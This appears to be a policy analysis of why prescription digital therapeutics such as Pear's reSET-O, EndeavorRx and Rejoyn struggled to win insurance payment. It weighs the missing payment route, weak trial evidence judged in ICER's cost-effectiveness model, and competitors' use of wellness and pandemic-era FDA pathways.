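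The bill also would not settle whether the apps should be treated as drugs or devices. AMCP's experts complained that the 2023 version provided only for the kind of code used in medical claims, which could accidentally push the apps out of the pharmacy benefit. The 2025 version also provides only for that kind of code.

Concerns about cost held up the earlier version of the bill. Legislators feared that it could add tens of billions of dollars to Medicare spending, and the Congressional Budget Office declined to estimate the cost because it didn't know how, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Access to Prescription Digital Therapeutics Act reintroduced in Congress*. Advocates hoped an estimate could be based on spending figures from Germany, which already pays for such apps. One senator and one representative from each party introduced the current version on May 8, 2025, and it went to committee.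 The bill tracker Congress.wiki listed no later progress on the House bill as of May 2026, and the official Senate record showed no later action as of that June. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Makers of other medical software have a similar complaint. Bettelheim and Owens reported in *DEA telemedicine rule settles prescribing flap* (December 2026) that clinical AI tools still had no single standard route to payment, and that device and technology companies were pressing CMS for a dedicated system.

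### States that paid anyway

A few state Medicaid programs covered prescription digital therapeutics without congressional action. *Therapeutic Evaluation and Utilization Analysis of Mental Health Prescription Digital Therapeutics* lists only Massachusetts and Florida as covering them in 2023. It omits Oklahoma, even though the state had made an agreement with Pear in 2022.

Massachusetts is the most informative case. MassHealth was the first Medicaid program to cover such a product, Jeffrey told AJMC, and it covered both reSET and reSET-O. Its contract with Pear set targets for enrollment and patient outcomes, and Pear got no payment if it missed them. MassHealth used the pharmacy route and automated the approvals. If a patient met the age requirement and was already taking a medication such as Suboxone, a brand of buprenorphine, the system approved reSET-O immediately. The program still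 had trouble with pharmacy restrictions and with combining data from different sources, and an app available only in English shut out many of the state's Medicaid patients.

The analysis of the first 300 patients found savings of $722,000, mostly from fewer hospital stays, emergency visits and detoxification services. MassHealth was due to analyze a second group when Pear went bankrupt. Pear also halted new prescriptions, so the states that covered its apps could no longer buy them. Jeffrey said in October 2025 that the apps now run through a specialty pharmacy with additional support services, an arrangement he considered more sustainable.

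Massachusetts helps the makers' case by showing that a willing insurer could get an app to patients through the pharmacy route and attach sensible conditions. It also weakens their case, because the state paid even without a federal category. The makers can fairly say that each such agreement took a custom contract and custom software, and that Pear ran out of money before it could make enough of them. Tai and colleagues call this kind of cost a "trailblazer tax," meaning that the first company pays to build a route that later companies can use for free.

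### Did reSET-O save money?

The $722,000 comes to about $2,400 per patient. In early 2022 Pear received an average of $1,353 for each paid prescription, so if the app caused the savings, they would have more than covered that price. Jeffrey said the state's findings closely matched results that Pear had submitted to the FDA and published, which also showed fewer admissions, emergency visits and detoxification episodes. Like the state's analysis, some of Pear's studies of reSET-O used insurance claims to compare patients' use of care before and after they started the app.

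This before-and-after comparison can overstate the app's savings. People often enter addiction treatment after an overdose, a hospital stay or a failed detoxification, so the months before treatment are unusually expensive, and costs would usually fall afterwards even if the app did nothing. reSET-O is for people taking buprenorphine, which itself keeps many patients out of the hospital. If patients started the drug and the app at around the same time, the comparison also attributes the drug's effect to the app.

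The state's results agree with Pear's before-and-after studies, but this adds little evidence because the same bias would push both in the same direction. The second Massachusetts group would have shown whether costs fell again, but not why. To find the cause, the analysts would have needed a comparison with similar patients who took the medication without the app. An economic model needs the same comparison. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a nonprofit that assesses whether treatments are worth their price, left the before-and-after claims studies out of its model of reSET-O. In a 12-month study in *Advances in Therapy*, Velez and colleagues (2022) compared patients who started the app with a control group who did not. This is a stronger design, though patients who start an app may be more motivated to recover.

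Paying only for results doesn't fully solve this problem either. It protected Massachusetts from paying when patients got no better, but gave the state less protection against paying for improvement that would have happened anyway.

### What insurers said they needed

*Insights into insurance coverage for digital therapeutics* (Gomez Lumbreras, Hurwitz and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of insurers' own views. It draws on five focus groups and one individual interview held between August and October 2022, after the first federal codes but before Pear's bankruptcy. The 22 participants were mostly pharmacists with more than 15 years of experience. An earlier abstract of the same study, *Payer Perspectives on Health Insurance Coverage for Digital Therapeutics* (Liang, Gómez-Lumbreras and colleagues), lists ten as employees of managed care organizations and four as employees of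 drug benefit managers. Two of the authors worked for Otsuka, the maker of Rejoyn.

Participants made 67 separate comments about evidence and 60 about barriers to coverage, including the need to rewrite benefit policies, rules against paying for nonprescription products, and uncertainty about billing. They therefore raised the makers' explanation nearly as often as the rival explanation, weak evidence. But they described evidence of effectiveness as a necessary condition for coverage and wanted it to resemble the evidence for drugs.

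Healthcare Economist, a blog that summarized the full paper, reports that 19 of 21 respondents would require a clinical trial before considering coverage, and 14 would require an FDA evaluation. Fifteen thought the pharmacy committee would probably handle the product, and the other six chose "other". Some doubted that the apps were real treatments, because patients could download something similar for free.

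AMCP's experts also wanted more evidence than the FDA requires, including studies that compare the apps with existing treatments.

These answers are somewhat suspect, because an insurer looks better asking for better trials than admitting that nobody has updated the claims system. They also describe only what insurers say they would do, and insurers' actual decisions are a better test.

### Insurers do pay for software they value

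The main objection to the makers' account is that insurers find a way to pay when they want a product. Six respondents in the 2022 interviews said that their organizations already covered digital therapeutics for diabetes, and three said that theirs covered products for mental health. A few organizations supplied digital therapeutics through existing clinical programs, so they did not have to choose between the pharmacy and medical benefits.

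Insurers' written policies strengthen the objection. Lakhan collected 57 current positions on specific products as of October 2026, and 54 were restrictive. Authorization and billing codes had not led to favorable decisions. One guideline from the insurer Anthem classified the apps it listed, including 15 in the study, as "not medically necessary for any indication". Yet a separate guideline shows that Anthem knows how to cover therapeutic software. It accepted two software-based treatments for lazy eye, Luminopia and CureSight, for patients in a certain age range who had already tried conventional treatment. Approval lasted 12 months, and renewal depended on whether patients used the treatment and their sight kept improving.

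AmeriHealth likewise refuses to cover prescription digital therapeutics under its medical benefits because it considers them experimental, and does not cite the lack of a category. But the two explanations can coexist. In one policy from Lakhan's collection, Blue Cross & Blue Shield of Rhode Island refused the same two products in its Medicare Advantage plans for insufficient evidence and in its commercial plans because the contract excluded them. Lakhan chose the documents by hand, and refusals may be easier to find than approvals, so the counts don't show how common refusal is nationally.

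In support of the makers' view, Jeffrey argued that the concerns of clinicians and payers often reflect unfamiliarity more than real gaps in the evidence. If so, an insurer may call a product "experimental" without having looked at it closely. This explanation fits UnitedHealthcare's blanket refusal in 2023 better than it fits a guideline that assesses products by name.

A better reply is that the lack of payment helped cause the lack of evidence. AMCP's experts described a cycle in which venture investors want quick returns, so companies can't afford long trials. Insurers refuse to pay without the trials, sales stay low, and the investors leave. A reliable payment route would have given companies a reason, and the money, to run better studies. This reply is plausible, but accepting it means dropping part of the original claim, because if the evidence was thin, insurers were not refusing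 products already shown to work well.

Lakhan (2025), writing from the medical office of Click Therapeutics, acknowledged in *Digital Step Therapy* that payers also worry about how the apps compare in cost with generic drugs. An insurer may accept that an app works and have a way to pay for it, but still prefer a cheaper generic drug.

### What should happen once a route exists

If the lack of a payment route was the main obstacle, opening one should change the results even if the products stay the same. Insurers, which paid for half of Pear's filled prescriptions in early 2022, should start paying a much larger share of claims. Clinicians should prescribe more once they expect patients to get the treatment. Within a few years, private insurers should adopt Medicare's codes and drop their blanket refusals, and companies with trial evidence similar to Pear's should be able to support themselves.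 If weak evidence was the obstacle, insurers will keep refusing to pay, citing a lack of medical necessity. If weak demand was the obstacle, few clinicians will submit claims.

These predictions can be checked because Germany opened a national payment route in 2020 and Medicare opened a narrower one in 2025. The check has to be limited to products that qualify. Molnar told Fierce Healthcare that Medicare's new codes cover only half of the existing digital therapeutics for mental health. They leave out Regulora, for example, which treats irritable bowel syndrome related to anxiety. Low total spending under the codes would therefore prove little, but the makers would find it much harder to explain low use of the apps that qualify.

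## The view that the evidence was too weak to pay for

Technology assessors, many insurers and some academic psychiatrists think the companies failed because they never showed enough benefit to justify their prices. The FDA had judged each product only for the use on its label, but insurers also wanted to know how it compared with existing care and how long the benefit lasted.

Albitar, Ulisse and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Mental Health*, take the strongest position, advising clinicians to treat FDA authorization as permission to sell a product and not as evidence that it works. That is too strong for reSET and EndeavorRx, because the FDA weighs effectiveness in De Novo classification, the route both products took. But the FDA can find a product effective at something that matters only indirectly to patients and insurers.

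### Four pivotal trials

The table shows the pivotal trial (the main trial supporting a product's claim of effectiveness) for each of four products. A difference is conventionally considered statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

| Product | Participants and length | Comparison group | Main outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
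| reSET | 399 adults with addictions other than opioids; 12 weeks | Usual outpatient treatment | Abstinence in the last four weeks | 40.3% with the program, 17.6% without; significant |
| reSET-O | 170 adults with opioid addiction; 12 weeks | Same medication, counseling and rewards, without the program | Days of continuous abstinence | 5.5 more days with the program; not significant |
| EndeavorRx (STARS-ADHD) | 348 children aged 8 to 12 with ADHD; 4 weeks | A word game | Score on a computerized attention test | Gain of 0.93 points, against 0.03; significant |
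| Rejoyn (Mirai) | 386 adults with depression, all on an antidepressant; 6 weeks | Sham app | Score on a depression scale | Fall of 9.03 points, against 7.25; just short of significant |

reSET has the best result of the four, and its claim is close to what patients want. The FDA authorized it to increase abstinence and to keep people in outpatient treatment. However, both patients and staff knew who was getting the program, and the program came with prizes for clean drug tests and finished lessons. The comparison group got no prizes. The trial therefore supports the whole package, in which the software replaced about two hours of counseling a week, but it can't show how much the lessons contributed. An insurer might reasonably wonder whether the prizes alone would have done as well.

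EndeavorRx has the widest gap between its authorized claim and what buyers wanted. Parents want their child to finish homework and get through a school day. The FDA authorized the game to improve attention as measured by a computer test, which takes about 20 minutes and scores how quickly, consistently and accurately a child responds to signals on a screen. The label warns that children may not improve in typical behavioral symptoms such as hyperactivity. In STARS-ADHD, ratings by parents and clinicians improved about as much in the children who played the word game as in those who played EndeavorRx.

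Even on the attention test, the average gain was modest. Albitar and colleagues cite 1.4 points as the smallest clinically meaningful change on this score, which is one and a half times the EndeavorRx group's average gain. The same review cites a pooled analysis of 14 trials of game-based ADHD treatments, with 1,183 participants, in which parents and teachers reported improvement but medication worked better. The children in STARS-ADHD were not taking ADHD medication, so insurers could not use the trial to decide whether to pay for the game on top of a cheap generic stimulant.

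Rejoyn's claim is much broader. Otsuka (2024) describes the app as intended to reduce the symptoms of depression. Those symptoms are central to the illness, and the Mirai trial measured them directly on a standard 0-to-60 scale. But the effect was small. The sham group improved about four-fifths as much as the Rejoyn group, a difference of 1.78 points (p = 0.057).

That primary analysis covered 354 people. A supporting analysis of all 386 found a significant difference of 2.12 points (p = 0.021). The two estimates are close, and both point to a small benefit after six weeks. The argument over significance therefore matters less than it seems, although a strict reader would count Mirai as a near miss because the significant result did not come from the primary analysis. FDA clearance did not require Otsuka to show that a two-point difference lasts or is worth paying for.

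### The trial behind reSET-O

In December 2020, while Pear was still a private company, the nonprofit Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER) published a review of reSET-O and two other addiction apps, Connections and DynamiCare. *Digital Health Technologies as an Adjunct to Medication Assisted Therapy* (Tice, Whittington and colleagues, 2020) found no randomized trial of any of the three in people taking medication for opioid addiction. For reSET-O, the FDA had relied on a trial of an older program with similar lessons.

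Researchers ran that trial between 2007 and 2010 at one clinic in Little Rock, Arkansas. All 170 participants took buprenorphine, saw a counselor for half an hour every two weeks and earned rewards for drug-free urine samples. The researchers randomly chose 92 of them to also work through therapy lessons. The trial was designed to detect whether the lessons helped patients stay continuously abstinent for longer, and they made no significant difference. But the patients who got the lessons had 9.7 more days of abstinence in total, and 20% of them dropped out of treatment, compared with 36% of the others.

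The FDA cleared reSET-O to keep patients in treatment, so the product's claim rests on the dropout figures, but the researchers had expected no difference in dropout. Tice and colleagues took the usual view among statisticians that when a trial misses its main outcome, its other findings are ideas to test in the next trial. A study that measures many things will often turn up a difference in one of them by chance.

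They also found several weaknesses in how the researchers ran the trial. Of 206 people who agreed to take part, the researchers excluded 36 before random assignment, some for reasons not in the trial's rules. The two groups differed in sex, previous treatment and income, with a monthly income of $1,000 in one group and $1,808 in the other. There was no sham program, so patients who missed out on the new therapy may have been disappointed and quit. That would widen the gap in dropout even if the lessons did nothing.

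Pear had also changed the treatment considerably by the time it reached the market.

| | Program in the trial | reSET-O |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Computer at the clinic | Patient's own phone |
| Setting | About 30 minutes at each of three clinic visits a week | Wherever and whenever the patient chooses, without supervision |
| What earns a reward | Each drug-free urine sample | Finished lessons and drug-free samples, with an element of chance |
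| Value over 12 weeks | Up to $997.50 | About $110 on average, in gift cards |

A phone app may reach people who can't get to a clinic three times a week, but it may also be much easier to ignore. Nobody had compared the phone version with the clinic version, so the lower dropout rate in Little Rock was weak evidence for what would happen to someone using the app alone at home.

Pear later published another analysis of the trial, in which 75.9% of the program group and 60.6% of the comparison group were abstinent in the last four weeks. Tice and colleagues pointed to a smaller advantage in the same publication. Over the full 12 weeks, 28% of scheduled tests in the program group showed abstinence, against 24% in the comparison group. Missing samples probably account for much of the difference between the two results, because the second calculation counts every missed test as drug use. That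 is harsh on patients who forgot a visit but reasonable for those who dropped out and relapsed.

Patients cared about more than retention or test results. The patient organizations that ICER consulted described staying in treatment as a stand-in for what people want, such as a job, a home and their family's trust. Staying for six months to two years or more is associated with those outcomes. The trial ended after 12 weeks and measured none of them.

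ICER put the evidence to an independent panel of clinicians, researchers and patient advocates in November 2020. The panel voted 10 to 3 that the evidence was inadequate to show that adding reSET-O to standard care gave a net health benefit. It reached the same conclusion about Connections and DynamiCare by 13 to 0. Eight members rated reSET-O as low value for money at its price at the time, five rated it intermediate and none rated it high. The panel did not find that reSET-O failed to work, and ICER itself rated the app "comparable or incremental", meaning that it was unlikely to be worse than standard care and might be a little better.

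### Why a fair price depended on what happened after week 12

ICER also estimated what reSET-O would be worth if the dropout result were real. It measured benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in full health as 1 and a year in poorer health as a fraction. US assessors often consider a treatment reasonable value if it costs no more than $100,000 to $150,000 per QALY gained.

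Tice and colleagues modeled two groups of patients, one with reSET-O and one without. For the first 12 weeks they used the results from Little Rock, so the reSET-O group ended that period with more people still on medication. After that, they assumed both groups dropped out at the same rate. The reSET-O group's lead shrank but never disappeared, and over five years it added up to about 29 days (0.08 years) of extra treatment per patient. Treatment is valuable in the model partly because it keeps people out of the hospital. Four weeks of hospital care cost an average of $379 for a patient on medication and $1,033 for one who had stopped and gone back to opioids.

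Pear told ICER that it received an average of $1,219 for each course after discounts. Lower spending elsewhere offset $445 of this, so the net cost was $774. The health gain was 0.00637 QALYs, or a little over two days in full health. The net cost per QALY was therefore about $121,500, which is within the usual range.

The same figures give the highest price an insurer should pay:

price = savings on other care + (value of one QALY × QALYs gained)

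At $100,000 per QALY, the fair price is $445 + $637, or about $1,080. At $150,000, it is $445 + $955, or $1,400. ICER rounded the bottom of the range to $1,100 in its public summary. Pear's price of about $1,200 was therefore near the middle of the range ICER considered fair, despite the very negative vote in the report.

Nobody had followed reSET-O patients past week 12. ICER also ran the model for just those 12 weeks, which amounts to assuming that the benefit ends with the program.

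| | Benefit continues (five years) | Benefit stops at week 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Savings on other care | $445 | $104 |
| Net cost per patient | $774 | $1,115 |
| QALYs gained | 0.00637 | 0.00204 |
| Cost per QALY | $121,500 | $547,000 |
| Price range at $100,000 to $150,000 per QALY | $1,080 to $1,400 | About $310 to $410 |

The last figure in the table comes from putting the 12-week results into the formula above. About two-thirds of reSET-O's fair price therefore depended on an effect that no one had measured. The model was also sensitive to how much the program reduced dropout. In the trial, the odds of staying in treatment were 2.3 times as high with the program, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.60. If the true figure was 2.0 or less, reSET-O cost more than $150,000 per QALY even if the benefit lasted.

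Other trials of the older program gave little reason to expect better retention. In a 2008 trial, the share of patients still in treatment at 12 weeks was the same with the program and rewards as with buprenorphine alone. By week 23 the program group was slightly ahead, at 62% against 58%. In a 2014 trial with methadone, 38.8% of patients in each group remained after a year. The program replaced part of standard treatment in the methadone trial, so equal retention could mean that the software did as well as the care it replaced. That might interest a clinic short of counselors, but Pear was selling reSET-O as an addition to care and charging extra for it.

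Insurers benefit from assessments like this one, so its funding matters. Tice and colleagues state that no insurer funded the work, although ICER gets about 19% of its revenue from insurers, drug companies and similar firms for a separate policy program. Two health plans, Harvard Pilgrim and Kaiser, helped fund a later journal summary, according to the disclosures in *The effectiveness and value of digital health technologies* (2021). However, readers can check the main criticisms without relying on ICER, because the trial itself shows that it lasted 12 weeks and missed its main outcome.

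### Later findings on opioid software

Five years later, the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), an evaluator funded entirely by a private foundation, reviewed a wider group of products from 16 companies in *Virtual Opioid Use Disorder Solutions* (2025). Twelve of the companies prescribe addiction medication online, usually with therapy or other support. The other four sell digital support to supplement treatment a patient gets elsewhere, which is closer to what reSET-O does. PursueCare, which now owns reSET-O, is among the 12, but PHTI assessed it as an online prescribing service, so its rating doesn't apply to the app.

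PHTI found 14 studies that compared retention with usual medication treatment. Retention ranged from about the same to slightly better, and on average patients stayed in treatment 13 days longer over six months. Because dropping out can be fatal for these patients, the gain matters, but it is small.

The four add-on products raised total health spending because the savings from better retention did not cover their price. PHTI assumed a price of $205 a month, or $1,230 over six months, almost exactly what Pear received for a course of reSET-O in 2020. If an add-on achieves the average gain, an insurer pays about $95 for each extra day of treatment, before counting any savings. PHTI concluded that these products would need to improve retention more to justify wider use at current prices.

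Two of the four add-on companies, DynamiCare Health and CHESS Health, make the apps that ICER's panel had voted down 13 to 0. The panel objected in 2020 that there was almost no evidence. By 2025 PHTI rated the evidence for add-on products as relatively certain, but still reached an unfavorable result. Better research can show that a product helps but not enough to justify its price.

The companies also argued that software could reach people who get no treatment. Only about a quarter of adults who need treatment for opioid addiction receive medication. But PHTI found no evidence that these services disproportionately enrolled people new to treatment. They mostly served patients who were already in care or would have found it in person.

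### The replies from companies and patient groups

Pear, the Digital Therapeutics Alliance and several patient groups objected to ICER's draft. ICER's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Evidence Report* (2020) prints their comments with ICER's answers. ICER accepted some of the objections and revised its analysis in three ways that made reSET-O look better. It replaced its original price with the lower one that Pear received, stopped counting clinicians' time on the dashboard as a separate cost, and used American instead of British ratings of patients' quality of life.

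Pear calculated that with all its proposed corrections, reSET-O would save about $16,500 per patient over five years, while ICER's final model showed a net cost of $774. The gap shows how little the trial had settled. Much of the dispute was about abstinence. Pear wanted the model to assume that more reSET-O patients would be abstinent after week 12 and that those patients would have much lower health care and crime costs. ICER refused because no study had shown a difference in abstinence after the program ended.

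**Blinding.** Shatterproof, a group that campaigns for better addiction treatment, argued that behavioral treatments can rarely meet the standards of drug trials. Patients know whether they are getting therapy, so they can't be blinded as they would be with a placebo pill, yet insurers pay for therapy. Pear added that ICER had given higher ratings to other treatments without blinded trials, including diabetes prevention programs and CAR-T, a cell therapy for cancer. ICER replied that the diabetes programs had been tested in several good randomized trials, and that surgeons run trials with sham operations. Some of those trials showed that popular knee operations worked no better than a placebo.

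The industry's own research has weakened the claim that blinding an app is impossible. STARS-ADHD used a word game as its control, and Otsuka's trial used a sham version of Rejoyn. The Mirai protocol, *Evaluating the Efficacy of a Digital Therapeutic (CT-152)*, explains that the sham was meant to separate the effects of the treatment from those of simply using an app. This distinction matters more for software than for a therapist, because if most of the benefit comes from doing something soothing on a phone every day, patients can get it from a free app. CAR-T is also a poor comparison, since knowing which treatment a patient received is unlikely to put their cancer into remission, while disappointment can easily make someone quit a program.

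The complaint about a double standard is still partly fair. Insurers rarely demand a sham-controlled trial before they pay a counselor, and the counseling in an ordinary clinic may be no better tested than reSET-O. But insurers were already paying for the counselor, and Pear was asking them to pay about $1,200 on top of that.

Pear defended its short trials by pointing out that the FDA had approved drugs for tobacco and opioid addiction based on 12-week studies, and that addiction patients are hard to follow for longer because so many leave treatment. ICER answered that a lifelong condition needs longer trials, preferably of one to two years. Pear was right about how the FDA approves drugs, but insurers pay for drugs differently from how they were asked to pay for reSET-O. An insurer buys buprenorphine month by month and stops paying when the patient stops taking it, so a drug that works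 only while the patient takes it can still be good value. reSET-O was a 12-week course with a single price, and on ICER's figures that price made sense only if the benefit outlasted the course.

Pear objected strongly to the statement that there were no clinical trials of reSET-O. The FDA had accepted the older program as equivalent, and Pear said that US Pharmacopeia, which sets quality standards for medicines, had reached a similar conclusion about the content. Pear considered the lessons to be the treatment, and thought moving them from a computer to a phone changed only how they were delivered. ICER thought the rewards and clinic visits were also part of the treatment, and compared Pear's position to using a trial of an occasional injection to get a daily pill approved.

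Patients Rising Now, a patient group, made the related argument that software changes so quickly that a long trial would always test an outdated version. reSET-O had already gone through six versions by August 2020. This is a good reason not to demand a new trial after every update, but it is less convincing as a defense of the 2014 trial, because cutting the typical reward from hundreds of dollars to about $110 is a bigger change than a software update.

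Pear's best response was to collect data on people using the actual app. It reported on more than 3,000 patients who had started reSET-O, about half of whom completed every lesson. Abstinence in the last four weeks was 66% if patients with missing data are counted as using drugs, and 91% if they are left out (Albitar et al.). The study included only people who had filled their prescription and finished at least one lesson, so they were probably more motivated than average. It does show that many people will use such an app for three months, which had been in serious doubt. But it had no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened without the app.

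### How well weak evidence explains the refusals

The evidence was thin enough to justify an insurer's caution, but that doesn't show that insurers refused because they had studied it. Tice and colleagues looked for coverage policies on opioid apps at several large insurers, including Anthem and Cigna, and at two state Medicaid programs, and found none. In late 2020 these payers had apparently published no decision, which fits the makers' complaint that nobody was responsible for reviewing the products. A few smaller payers were already covering reSET-O, including RemedyOne, a drug benefit manager with 2.5 million members. Weak evidence better explains the refusals that came later, when insurers began to assess products by name.

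A cautious insurer also had options besides paying in full or refusing. ICER (2020) suggested paying only for results or running small pilots to fill the gaps in the evidence, and Massachusetts tied its payments to results. ICER also asked the FDA to sort digital health products into clear groups and set evidence requirements for each that would be useful to insurers as well as to the agency. At the time, the word "authorized" covered both reSET, with its large difference in abstinence, and reSET-O, whose trial had missed its main outcome. An insurer had to read the trials to tell the two apart, and one that didn't have the time could refuse both.

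Pear's insomnia program, Somryst, fits this explanation worst. It promised what patients with insomnia want, and an earlier web version with equivalent content had been tested in randomized trials. An analysis funded by Pear ranked it most likely to work best, ahead of face-to-face therapy and sleeping pills. If insurers had decided what to pay for based on evidence, Somryst should have been Pear's easiest product to sell them. But it did worse with insurers than the addiction apps, perhaps because states were desperate for anything that might help with opioids, while insurers already had cheap generic pills for sleep.

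## The view that competitors could avoid the category

Somryst, which Pear could provide only by prescription, also had a competitor that needed neither a prescription nor FDA clearance. That competitor was Big Health's Sleepio, which teaches much the same behavioral techniques for insomnia. In April 2020, a month after the FDA cleared Somryst, a temporary pandemic policy let Big Health offer Sleepio to people with diagnosed insomnia before the agency had reviewed it.

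Some people in the industry think cases like this explain why the prescription companies failed. Calling a product a treatment meant clinical trials, FDA review, a prescription requirement and limits on the company's claims. Competitors could avoid most of that by describing similar software differently, and could still sell to many of the same people. The 2022 interviews showed that insurers had noticed the overlap too.

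### One anxiety exercise, three purposes

An app might ask the user to write down a worry, list the evidence for and against it, and then rate how likely the feared event is. Three companies could offer this same exercise but describe its purpose differently. The descriptions below are invented, but they follow the three examples that Guerrieri showed the FDA's advisory committee.

| Stated purpose | Regulatory group | What the company must do before sale |
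|---|---|---|
| "Step back from everyday worries and feel less stressed" | Not a device | Nothing |
| "Helps people diagnosed with anxiety practice a coping skill when their anxiety rises" | Possibly a device, but under enforcement discretion | Nothing, unless the FDA changes its policy |
| "Treats generalized anxiety disorder in adults, alongside a clinician's care" | Class II prescription device | Get 510(k) clearance, with clinical data on this app, and meet the other special controls |

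The exercise is equally likely to work in all three apps. An app moves from the first group to the second if its maker names a diagnosis, and to the third if its maker promises to treat the disorder.

Some addiction apps could also avoid the category. According to the FDA's briefing paper, the agency exercises enforcement discretion over software that gives people recovering from addiction educational information, reminders or motivational guidance. reSET does much more than that, but a clinic on a tight budget might not have thought the difference was worth more than $1,000 a patient.

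However, wording alone doesn't settle a product's category. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims warns that the FDA may claim authority over otherwise excluded software based on its intended use. A company that wrote "everyday worries" in the app store and then pitched the app to psychiatric clinics as a treatment would be taking a legal risk, although the FDA would have to notice the app among tens of thousands of others.

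### Selling an app as a wellness product

Congress created the wellness exclusion in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. A company that stays within it doesn't have to show the FDA any evidence of benefit, though advertising law still applies. In 2016 Lumos Labs, which now makes LumosityRx, paid $2 million to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that it had deceived customers about what its brain-training games could do. But such enforcement comes after the sale and reaches few companies.

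The FDA revised its wellness guidance on January 6, 2026, as part of an effort, in the agency's words, to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" (quoted in Danzis and Dworkin, 2026, *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software*). In the most notable change, the FDA now treats some products with sensors that estimate body measurements without breaking the skin as wellness products, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *A Relaxing 2026*. This matters more to makers of watches and rings than to makers of therapy apps.

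Danzis and Dworkin found the revisions more measured than some had expected. Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, saw no "sea change" and noted that the guidance is not binding. For therapy exercises, the category's boundary is therefore roughly where it was when Pear failed.

### The pandemic policy of 2020

In April 2020, with many clinics closed to visitors, the FDA said it would not object if companies sold digital treatments for psychiatric disorders without 510(k) clearance, as long as the products created no undue risk. The agency also waived some administrative duties, such as registration. It recommended software testing and clear labeling but did not ask for a clinical trial.

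The policy went much further than the wellness exclusion because it let companies name an illness and offer to treat it. Big Health offered Sleepio for insomnia disorder and Daylight for generalized anxiety disorder, both without a prescription. Akili later used the policy to launch EndeavorOTC. Pear also used it for a limited release of its schizophrenia app in 2020, months before Novartis published the app's negative trial result.

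The policy lasted much longer than the clinic closures. The federal public health emergency ended in May 2023, and companies then had until that November to apply for authorization or stop selling. Pear's insomnia app therefore competed under the policy for almost its entire time on the market.

This is probably the best evidence that the category's borders did some harm, since competitors could make much the same promises as Pear without the same review. However, researchers had tested Sleepio against a placebo program in a randomized trial published in 2012, and Big Health applied for FDA clearance of prescription versions of both its apps in 2023. The policy had let a well-tested insomnia program and an ineffective schizophrenia app onto the market on the same terms, so buyers could not assume that an app worked because it was on sale.

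### Over-the-counter sale

An over-the-counter device doesn't need a prescription, but the FDA still regulates it. In its briefing paper, the FDA mentions human factors testing, in which ordinary users try the product under observation, as a possible requirement, along with special labeling or setup instructions. It can be difficult to show that people can use a psychiatric app safely on their own, because they may have to recognize their own condition and notice if it gets worse.

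Pear could not simply have switched to over-the-counter sales as Akili did, because the FDA would first have had to change reSET's prescription-only device type or create a new one. Selling over the counter can also rule out insurance payment, since some insurers don't cover nonprescription products.

### Software tied to a drug

Drug companies have another option, which the FDA set out in final guidance on October 20, 2026. It covers software that a drug company, or someone acting for it, distributes for use with one of its prescription medicines. Craven (2023), in *FDA releases guidance on labeling of drug use-related software outputs*, reported that the draft defined such software as showing users material that supplements or explains the company's drug. The draft text, reproduced by Innolitics, excluded developers with no connection to the drug company, even if they meant their software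 for use with a particular drug. An independent company like Pear would therefore have needed a drug company as a partner to use this option.

The guidance deals with three practical matters: when an app belongs on the drug's official label, when its content counts as promotion, and what the company has to send to the agency. According to the FDA's announcement, the answer depends on which of two kinds of app it is:

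- An app connected to a medical device, such as one paired with an asthma inhaler, should generally appear on the drug's label, because the software plays a central part in how patients use the medicine.
- A standalone app, such as a symptom tracker, dose reminder or coaching tool, belongs on the label if the company can show that it is essential for safe and effective use or that it has a meaningful clinical benefit.

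In most cases, the FDA will treat what a companion app displays to patients as promotional material. Drug companies generally submit such material when they first use it, without waiting for approval. A coaching app can therefore reach patients without a trial showing that it helps, although its content must still follow drug advertising rules. A company that wants to claim on the drug's label that the app provides a clinical benefit needs real evidence.

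The guidance does not give treatment software a general exemption from device rules. In the 2023 draft, the FDA expected to keep reviewing some of these apps as devices, so a program that itself treats depression would not avoid those rules by coming with an antidepressant. The attraction is partly commercial, because the drug company can pay for the app out of sales of the drug, which already has a route to coverage. *Policy Brief PDURS* (2026), from ATA Action, the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, praises the framework as deregulatory and says clinicians can offer the software without extra cost.

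That doesn't guarantee the app will last. Bureaucracy Times' *FDA's New Prescription Drug App Guidance Confronts a Familiar Question* (2026) describes Teva's ProAir Digihaler, an asthma inhaler with built-in sensors, approved by the FDA in December 2018. Patients could review their inhaler use in an app and share the data with a clinician. The label stated that the app wasn't needed to take the medicine and had no established clinical benefit.

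A later trial followed 391 people with uncontrolled asthma for 24 weeks. The results favored the digital system, but the difference in a main comparison was within the margin of error, and the trial could not separate the app's effect from that of the rest of the system. Teva stopped US distribution of its Digihaler products in June 2024 and closed the app and the clinicians' dashboard.

The timing of these policies limits how much they can explain. The FDA did not publish even a draft of its drug-app guidance until five months after Pear's bankruptcy, and it first authorized Akili's over-the-counter product in 2024. While Pear was selling its apps, the main options open to competitors were wellness claims, enforcement discretion and the pandemic policy.

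### Woebot

Woebot Health worked both inside and outside the category for eight years. The psychologist Alison Darcy founded the company, which launched its chatbot, Woebot, on Facebook Messenger in 2017. Woebot used CBT techniques to talk people through anxiety and low mood. It was not a generative AI system like ChatGPT, and its commercial version seems to have relied on scripted logic, according to the paper *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*.

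Woebot Health raised $8 million in 2018, $90 million in 2021 and $9.5 million in 2022, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). Digital Medicine Society's *Making behavioral health radically accessible* describes the company's plan to offer products ranging "from general wellness to FDA-cleared".

Woebot Health's candidate for clearance was WB001, an eight-week program for postpartum depression that combined the company's chatbot with CBT and parts of interpersonal psychotherapy. The FDA gave WB001 a Breakthrough Device designation in 2021. The designation gives a company earlier and more frequent advice from the agency, but not permission to sell the product.

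Woebot, the chatbot that people could use, stayed outside the prescription category. Its App Store listing called it a "mental health ally". The California Evidence-Based Clearinghouse's *Woebot for Adolescents* describes the version for teenagers as intended to help them "manage mood and anxiety symptoms", and notes that the FDA had not evaluated it. Yet its use came quite close to ordinary medical care. Under a partnership that began in 2023 with Akron Children's, an Ohio health system, clinicians recommended Woebot to patients aged 13 to 17 who showed signs of depression or anxiety at their annual checkups. Many families may not have seen much difference between that recommendation and a prescription.

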